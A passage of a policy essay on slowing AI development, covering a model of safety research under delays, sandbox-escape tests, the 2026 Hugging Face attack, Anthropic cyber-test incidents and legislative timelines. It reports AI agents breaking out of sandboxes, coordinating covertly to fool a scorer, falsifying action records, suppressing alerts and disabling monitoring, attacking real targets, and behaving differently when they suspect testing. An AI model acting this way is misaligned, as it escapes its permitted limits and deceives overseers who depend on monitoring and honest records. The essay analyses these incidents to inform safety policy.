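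In this model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of compute from 5 percent to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. At the usual 5 percent, a halving takes about eight months and the whole job takes almost four years.

The 17.2 months is only a minimum, because a company that devoted everything to safety would never build the next model. Under Gan's plan, "learn then replay", the company stops capability research for the first 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research while its stock of chips quadruples. It then follows the development schedule it would have followed at full speed, exactly a year late. With four times as many chips, the same work takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves seven eighths for safety research.

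Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the assumed productivity, it is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed productivity, Gan has neither found a plan that works nor proved that none exists. Customers would get no service for 30 months, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have received. If a regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as Gan assumes, the company could learn for only 7.5 months and keep serving customers during the replay. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of that value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

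The results depend on how companies use their chips during the delay. If a company pauses capability research and moves that compute to safety research, safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If it uses all its compute to serve customers, as in one version of the AI Futures Project's pause, safety knowledge grows half as fast as usual. A 12-month pause of the first kind can therefore produce more than four times as much safety knowledge as one of the second kind.

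A rate cap does not by itself move chips from capability research to safety research. In the previous section's freeze, a company's compute stays at its starting level and it finishes 13.7 months late. Extending Gan's equations to that case gives about a 63 percent chance of catastrophe. If the government instead freezes only capability research, and the company uses the chips that capability research would have received for safety research, the delay is the same but the chance falls to about 19 percent. The 63 percent figure is probably too low, because safety learning in Gan's model depends on its share of compute rather than the amount, so the figure leaves out any slowing of the AI that does safety research.

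### How much of this anyone has measured

Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how productive safety research is at reducing the risk of catastrophe. He takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the 12-month deadline from the AI Futures Project's judgments, along with its estimate that a strict limit on risk would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats that limit as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to get the same result, each month of safety research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

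The fall from 75 to 8 percent can't be evidence that a year of delay is worth having, because Gan assumed that a year of ordinary safety research would lower the risk by 35 percentage points. The model shows what follows when a company uses the year more intensively. He calls the numbers judgments, not estimates. Other forecasters put the initial risk far lower, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower initial risk doesn't change the 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds, because he scales the permitted hazard down with it.

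In the model, the delay needed roughly doubles each time the productivity of alignment research halves. Under a policy that slows development just enough to stay within the monthly limit, the company needs 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. People who disagree by a factor of four about how fast alignment research makes AI safer will therefore disagree about whether one year is enough or more than four are necessary. Much of the dispute between Amodei and the advocates of a long delay could come from such a difference.

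If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds state hazard. In that case, compute floors that use up the whole year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario. A rule that makes companies do research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes near the end, when the AI is most dangerous.

The basic model also assumes that knowledge gained from weak models fully protects people from strong ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value over the 18 months, learn then replay no longer works, even at the assumed productivity.

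### What safety researchers have lately done in a few months

Some recent results suggest that safety research can be very productive. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI agent works inside a deliberately weakened sandbox with something useful just outside it. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. A few months later, Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3 percent.

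A fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is about 3.7 halvings. In Gan's scenario, halving the hazard that many times would take almost 11 months with every chip devoted to safety research, and about two and a half years with the usual share. Anthropic reduced this one behavior by that much while also building more capable models. If the danger of losing control fell as quickly, even a short delay would be very valuable, and perhaps companies wouldn't need one.

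But the danger probably doesn't fall that quickly. Anthropic knew about the behavior and had a test for it, and developers can often train away a fault they can measure. The hazard in Gan's model includes faults that nobody has found yet. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, so its good behavior in testing may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

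*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a set of routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, built to test what Claude models do when they can get out. Recent models still reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. They have improved mostly in what they do afterward, behaving in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

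O'Rahilly and Kaviani took simple precautions. They told the model what the sandbox was for and what its rules were, gave it a way to report holes in the sandbox, and used a separate system to check the agent's actions before they ran. Precautions of this kind reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent, which would lower a rate of one in three to about one in 75. Several teams could develop such measures at the same time, without a new theory of how minds work. These measures are encouraging for anyone who thinks practical craft will be enough, but we can learn little from them about the serial research that worries Soares.

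Progress between versions has also been uneven. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, released between the other two, was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false. An outside partner also saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, though Anthropic rated this low in severity. A model can improve in one respect while getting worse in another, and a falling figure on a single test won't show that.

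It is harder to judge whether the sandbox gains carry over to stronger systems. Both Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 behave well in the test, which is encouraging because it suggests that Anthropic's methods work on more than one model. But O'Rahilly and Kaviani warn that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious harm once outside. If the harm from an average escape grows tenfold, a rate of 3.1 percent is about as dangerous as 31 percent was before. To learn how much protection carries over, researchers could apply the measures they developed on one generation to the next without adjusting them, and test for faults they hadn't trained against. A slower release schedule would give them more time for these comparisons, and the results would help estimate the number that Gan had to assume.

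### Slowing early or saving the delay

People who can get only a limited delay have to decide when to use it. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so people who start early may work on the wrong problem. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done far in advance has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

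Other work is better done early. A change of direction helps more the sooner it happens, and people trained early have longer to use their skills. Ord thinks an hour spent early on recruiting others could produce a hundred hours of work later. He was writing in 2014, when experts in a survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so the dangers he had in mind were decades away. Researchers can now study the faults of AI agents directly, which weakens his reason for waiting. His advice still suggests training people and building tools before the delay, and saving the delay itself for research that needs the most advanced models.

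The "surgical pause", an idea from the 2023 debate about pausing AI, takes this reasoning furthest. The leading developers would continue at full speed until just before AI becomes dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than their lead. If their nearest rival were two years behind, they would pause for almost two years. Researchers would have the most informative models to study, and the rival wouldn't overtake the leaders. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* favors a short, late pause for similar reasons.

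However, someone has to recognize the right moment to pause. Carlsmith treats the ability to track and forecast risk as a separate requirement from the ability to hold AI back, and a surgical pause depends heavily on both. In Gan's scenario, AI makes the second half of the progress toward top-expert-dominating ability in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in that period. A pause that begins in the final few weeks raises the total risk, because the existing model is already very dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

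Gan also calculates the best month to begin a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability compute to safety research. The best month depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and on how much knowledge from weaker models carries over to them.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
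|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where stronger models are much more informative and early knowledge also fades, and even there it gains only about three percentage points. If a government that misses the right month gets no pause at all, waiting is better only if the government has about a 94 percent chance of pausing in that month, and nobody has shown that much skill at forecasting AI.

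The advantage of an early start has limits. Month 0 in the table is when AI can take over a company's coding, so the results don't cover a delay that begins years before that. An early pause can also fail if the regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard below a set limit. In the last row of the table, no 12-month pause of this kind meets the limit of 0.0492. If the limit is about three times higher, only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 meets it. In an earlier pause, researchers learn too little that still protects people from the final models, and a later one begins after the hazard has exceeded the limit.

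Companies can also do more safety research early without slowing down. In his companion paper, Gan takes the extra compute from customers and leaves capability research unchanged. Using more of that compute at the beginning, when the resulting knowledge can protect the most future development, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Learn then replay reduces it much more, but this approach uses none of the lead.

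Most of the delay from a fixed rate cap comes late in development, without anyone having to choose a date. On Gan's path, freezing compute at its starting level delays the milestone the company would normally reach in month 6 by only 1.2 months. The month 12 milestone comes 5.3 months late, and the end of development comes 13.7 months late. The last three months of development would take more than seven. Researchers would therefore get most of their extra time with the most informative models, which are also the most dangerous to have around. That timing helps only if safety research is moving quickly by then, which is another reason to give safety researchers the freed chips.

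Politics may matter more than any of these calculations. Supporters of waiting often assume that the public will accept only one pause. They worry that an early one would produce no visible results, use up public support, and leave governments unable to act once the danger was obvious. Amodei thinks alignment researchers could have learned little from the models available when GPT-4 was released, so a pause soon afterward might well have had this outcome.

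Supporters of an early pause expect it to make later ones more likely, and they can argue that it would give governments and companies practice. Governments would have trained inspectors and working monitors, and companies would have learned how to stop and restart. Researchers could also use the time to make AI better at philosophy, long-term strategy and other kinds of thinking that a later pause would need, where nobody can quickly check an answer. An early slowdown seems more likely to lead to another if it produces results that outsiders can check, such as a drop in a dangerous behavior that also holds for the next generation of models.

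## Whether slower AI gives people time to act on warning signs

People who save a delay for the right moment need a way to recognize it. Most of them count on a warning sign, such as an accident or a bad test result that reveals a danger before it does great harm. A sign is useful only if it appears, someone notices it, people agree on what it means, and they act.

How often warning signs appear depends largely on how much work AI systems do. An agent that completes ten times as many tasks in a week has about ten times as many chances to misbehave. The time people need to notice a sign, agree about it and act depends mostly on how fast they can read records, argue about causes, rebuild computer systems and hold hearings. A rate cap slows the AI but not the people, so people get further with each response before the next incident.

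The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes, argues that AI companies used to get this time without having to plan for it, because human researchers were slow enough that people could study the latest model and repair their defenses before the next one arrived. Hammond expects these gaps between models to close as AI takes over its own development, and he wants companies to create artificial "buffers" between big jumps in capability.

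### Incidents every two months or every twenty

Suppose a serious incident happens every two months and a response takes six months to prepare. After the first incident, two more happen before the response is ready. If AI systems do a tenth as much, incidents happen every twenty months, and the response to the first is ready fourteen months before the second.

Real incidents happen at irregular intervals. If they happen at random with the same averages, slowing AI lowers the chance of at least one more during the six months of preparation from 95 percent to 26 percent.

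The argument that slower AI gives people time to act on warning signs assumes that danger grows with the amount AI does, and that companies don't make up for slower systems by running ten times as many. It also assumes that people survive the incident they learn from. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, the cap only postpones it.

A cap also slows the arrival of evidence. Suppose nobody acts until a third incident convinces them, and a response then takes six months to prepare. At full speed, the third incident comes in month 4 and the response is ready in month 10, after five incidents. If a cap cuts activity to a tenth, the third incident comes in month 40 and the response is ready in month 46, after three incidents. Fewer incidents happen under the cap, but people who saw the danger in month 0 have to argue for more than three years before others act.

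Some of the response may also depend on AI. If AI work takes up two of the six months and the cap slows it tenfold, the response takes 24 months and comes too late for the second incident. The cap would cause much less delay for work that many systems can share, such as searching old records for similar incidents.

### Eight weeks of missed signs at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented warning sign so far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it back to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. By May 26 an agent had used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team saw both kinds of behavior in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the server's failure in July did not know that agents had been using it as a message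 board.

The server failed on July 4 because the agents were using it so heavily. Security staff closed a loophole and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then restarted its tests of the models' hacking skills, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. The investigators, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, which they believed would check how they had found their answers. According to OpenAI, the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

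KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 led the company to discover the next day that its agents were responsible. OpenAI told the public on July 21, eight weeks after the internal team saw the first signs.

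Slower agents would have given Hugging Face more time to stop the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). At a tenth of the speed, it would have lasted about 25 days, and the defenders might have ended it before the agents got far. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. At a tenth of the speed, that warning would have come more than ten days before.

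It is less clear that slower agents would have helped OpenAI notice. A team had already seen the behavior, and the company lacked clear rules for when to escalate concerns. More time would have given staff more chances to tell the right people, but it would have helped only if someone did.

Aguirre's proposed cap might not have slowed the attack. By his rough estimate of the compute a model needs to handle text at human speed, 1,200 agents would use between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP/s, well below his limit of 10^20. They could have worked at eight times human speed and stayed within it. OpenAI would also have counted them as 1,200 separate systems, because it thought they could not communicate. And they were taking part in a safety test, and many people would exempt safety testing from a cap.

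### Which responses changed practice

| Date in 2026 | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From July 19 | OpenAI stops the tests and isolates the model behind most of the attack | Changed practice at once |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in part of its training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Changed practice for a time |
| August 18 | OpenAI requires monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests | Changed practice |
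| August 24 | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Demanded information |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | Gave others evidence to work with |
| August 26 | OpenAI says it is working toward automatic shutdown in severe cases | Promised a change |
| September 29 | AI companies sign voluntary commitments with the White House | Promised changes |
| September 30 | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | Demanded information |
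| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Asked a court to order changes |

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false; otherwise, they should stop the activity. An agent could therefore run for about an hour after the system first detects a problem, but at a tenth of its normal speed it would do only six minutes' worth of normal work in that time.

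The states moved more slowly. A group of them wrote to OpenAI in August, and Alabama's subpoena followed, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California sued almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those it objects to, but a court may take a long time to decide.

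California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, outsiders could learn from at most about a third of these warning signs.

By then there was another warning sign. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports from the complaint that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Monitoring was central to OpenAI's response to the July attack, so less than three months after announcing that attack, the company was dealing with a problem in its remedy, much as in the example where incidents are two months apart.

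Deciding on a response in advance saves time, because people then only have to agree that the conditions have been met. Senator Sanders tried to hold AI companies to such decisions. In an August letter to their leaders, he pointed out that OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" if capabilities reached a critical threshold before strong safeguards were ready. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that threshold for hacking. It delayed the release, tightened security and stopped some of its work, but continued other development. In February, Anthropic had already weakened its own promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

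Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, sees OpenAI's pause as a good sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. A rate cap can give companies more time, but one under commercial pressure may still end its pause before meeting those standards.

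### Incidents that lay unnoticed for months

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), Anthropic reports that it began the review on July 23 and had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the next day. Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. The earliest break-ins happened in April. Anthropic could reach two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

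In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, though the company found most of the others within a day of starting to look. Slower AI would have made little difference to this delay, because nobody was looking for such incidents.

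It took longer to agree on what the incidents meant. The test instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It withdrew that judgment on September 9. The models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and when researchers made the evidence clearer, Claude Mythos 5 usually kept attacking and stopped only if the evidence was unambiguous.

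Another incident took even longer to interpret. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared eighty days later, on October 23. By then Anthropic had a successor, Mythos 5.1. According to the news site The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. If development were slower, more of these investigations would finish in time to influence the next model.

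The interpretation of the Hugging Face attack changed as well. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) thought the agents had been trying to obtain test solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. That suggests a different remedy. Besides hiding test solutions better, a company also has to guard against agents that will attack the system that judges them.

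Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause similar to what advocates of a rate cap have in mind. In the spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them for flaws that rewarded cheating, so in April it stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month to let the checks catch up. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks and put them back only after repairing them.

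The freeze suggests that people can use extra time well, at least when they have a specific job and a way to tell when it is done. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that spring's wider security effort overlooked test runs, where all the incidents happened.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused some of its tests and training, and installed a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a human. It asked outside testers to follow new rules on isolation and monitoring. UK AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests. These changes were in place within months, but the independent investigation that Anthropic agreed on with METR had not begun when the company announced it in September.

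### Whether a sign from today's AI foretells later failures

A stronger system might fail in ways that today's models never do. Anthropic's experience gives some support to each side of this argument. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in earlier models, and someone who took those signs seriously could have predicted the kind of incident that followed. But the company's tests before release did not reveal how severe the faults in Mythos 5 were.

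Stronger systems may also leave records that are harder to interpret. When Anthropic gave one of its new monitors the record of Mythos 5's attack, the monitor missed the problem because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated. In the Hugging Face attack, agents developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but a false record can also mislead a human investigator.

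Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion in Anthropic's tests that it was being tested, and a pre-release version showed the same suspicion in a UK government test. That version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not show how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

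Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring that. In 43 percent of the transcripts, evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) complains that the company doesn't say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

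Bad behavior in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's researchers found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A model's suspicion that it is being tested mainly makes good results less reliable. As that happens, people will depend more on signs from real use, where an incident can hurt someone. A rate cap would space those incidents out, but it would not make a model's behavior in tests more representative of its behavior in real use.

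### When incidents do little harm

Amodei warns that the Hugging Face attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and cost little. Several such incidents in a row could make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rocket seals after earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA gradually began treating the damage as an acceptable risk.

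Something similar could happen with AI. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesperson replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. A fault that every company shares can start to seem normal, even though it may be more alarming than one company's mistake. Under a rate cap, people would see fewer harmless incidents each year to get used to, and they would have more time to forget each one.

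In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to study when disasters lead to new policy. He called such disasters focusing events, meaning sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. These events reliably drew attention to a problem, but the attention led to new policy much less reliably. New policy was more likely when an organized group of experts had proposals ready. Engineers and seismologists pressed for buildings that were safer in earthquakes, but no comparable group worked on hurricanes, and politicians mostly discussed relief for the victims.

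The Hugging Face attack fits most of Birkland's definition, and AI safety groups already had proposals ready. But it had no visible victims, and people already disagreed about AI. Birkland found that a nuclear accident tended to reinforce the existing quarrel over nuclear power. A swarm of hacking agents could do the same for AI, because one side would see a reason to stop and the other would see a security fault to fix.

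Even when a disaster changes the law, the change takes time. The tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months later, in August 1990, although Congress had been debating the subject for more than a decade. A law that took 17 months to follow a serious AI incident would come after nine incidents, counting the first, if they happened every two months, but after only one if they happened every twenty months.

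The law might still address the wrong danger. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, Congress pushed for better detection of explosives, but the hijackers of September 2001 carried knives. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble the attack on Hugging Face. In the example with incidents twenty months apart, people would have fourteen months after finishing one response to look for faults that have not yet caused an incident. They would have to do this when AI accidents were no longer in the news.

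## What legislatures and regulators do with extra time

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data center in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. He points out that AI models took only four years to get from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and he worries that governments' recent steps are at least a year behind. He grants that governments are often slow for good reason, because they have grave powers and should not use them hastily.

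### What sets the pace of a law

Lawmakers need evidence before they write rules. AI can search incident reports far faster than a committee's staff can, but nobody can collect evidence about accidents that haven't happened. Anthropic suspected in 2023 that AI would become dangerous but didn't know what form the danger would take, so Amodei thinks a law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main risks. He has seen this with Anthropic's own safety rules, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95 percent of the effort.

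Drafting is quick by comparison. The sponsors of the main federal AI bill published a 269-page draft in June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and introduced a revised bill on the draft's central subject seven weeks later. AI could shorten this work further, but only by a few weeks.

Bargaining took up most of the 39 months that the European Union's AI Act needed to get from proposal to entry into force. The European Parliament took almost 26 months to settle its position, while the member governments settled theirs. The two sides then negotiated for almost six months, and votes, legal checks and translation took the last eight. If AI had done the checks and translations overnight, the EU would have saved at most those eight months, because the rest of the time depended on parties and governments reaching agreement.

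After a law passes, technical experts often have to write standards that tell companies how to comply. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce AI standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Money could pay for more full-time experts, and AI could prepare drafts, but national bodies would still need time to comment and vote.

Regulators also write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them. The US Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules in 2009 and found that agencies had taken about four years on average to finish one. Higher salaries could speed up hiring, since AI companies pay specialists far more than governments do.

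Court challenges come last, and legislators can shorten them in advance by naming the court that will hear them and setting deadlines. In April 2024, President Biden signed the law forcing the sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it nine months later. President Trump then repeatedly postponed its enforcement.

Most of these stages move at the speed of the people involved, so a rate cap that slowed their AI assistants would delay the work only a little. A uniform cap could therefore help lawmaking more than it would help alignment research that depends on chips.

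### Postponing the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind today's chatbots. Governments and Parliament were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added rules for such models. A year later, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties on these models with codes of conduct, but the final law kept binding duties.

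The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, with different starting dates for its parts. In July 2026, the EU moved several of those dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 |
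| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Official environments for trying out new AI | August 2026 | August 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The rules for stand-alone systems of this kind will start to apply six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them.

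The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that changed the dates, was meant to simplify the Act, reduce the burden on companies and fix acknowledged problems in carrying it out, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives a more specific reason for the delay. Companies were supposed to have standards and guidelines before the high-risk duties began, but these were not ready. More funding might have produced them sooner.

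The EU postponed its AI rules much faster than it had made them. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the change took effect eight months later, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. A short amendment is easier to agree on than a new law, and lawmakers also faced a deadline.

The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were ready, with the later dates as the latest possible start. Parliament and the governments chose fixed dates instead, and Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, lists them. A fixed date keeps some pressure on the people writing the standards, although they missed an earlier one.

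Besides delaying parts of the reopened Act, lawmakers used it to ban AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material. The ban starts on December 2, 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission's proposal did not include it. Early in 2026, users of the chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualized pictures of real people, and the EU could respond within the year because it already had a bill in progress.

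### California's second attempt

California needed two bills to regulate developers of the largest AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required these developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people used them. He asked a group of experts for advice.

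The experts published their final report in June 2025. Wiener rewrote a newer bill, SB 53, to follow much of it, and Newsom signed that bill on September 29, a year after his veto. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the law protects employees who warn of danger. The law does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down.

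New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed and the modest ones that became law mostly resemble what the industry was already doing.

### A federal bill without a vote

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. They released an early draft, the Great American AI Act, for comment on June 4, 2026. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release. LawAI, a research group, advised against passing the draft but thought a similar bill with stronger federal powers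 and a narrower override would be an excellent first step.

The sponsors introduced the revised bill on July 23, after seven weeks of comment that improved it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Rep. Scott Peters credits researchers and civil society groups with improving the bill. The advocacy group ARI agreed in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill had improved, but still wanted critical changes.

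Under the bill described in Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish safety frameworks, and an outside auditor would check each year that the developers followed them. The very largest developers would also have to give a licensed verifier access to their records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model or suspend work on it.

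Such an order would last 45 days while provisional and 90 days once final, and the Secretary could renew it only after finding again that the risk exists. The bill makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress would have to pass another law before officials could use that risk to justify a cap lasting years.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to finish each of the most important sets of rules, about an eighth of the average time in the 2009 study. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 4 × 10^24, and the law would not cover the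 new model.

Congress already had plenty of AI bills to consider. Eleven cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act wanted to add rules on containing AI and have the committee consider the bill that month. Other members proposed a federal testing program or a compulsory "kill switch".

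Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no bill with enough support to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves and feared that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump called the danger a "hoax". The Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, pointed to the short time left in the session and the other bills waiting. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that, by the end of September, it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the midterm elections.

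More time would ease the shortage of floor time but would not settle the disagreement over whether to regulate AI at all. A two-year delay would last as long as one Congress, and bills that have not passed when a Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next.

### The White House Accord

The president and the companies moved much faster. On September 15, after a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, Johnson said he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

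The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". It leaves room for later laws, and Amodei told reporters it was only a start.
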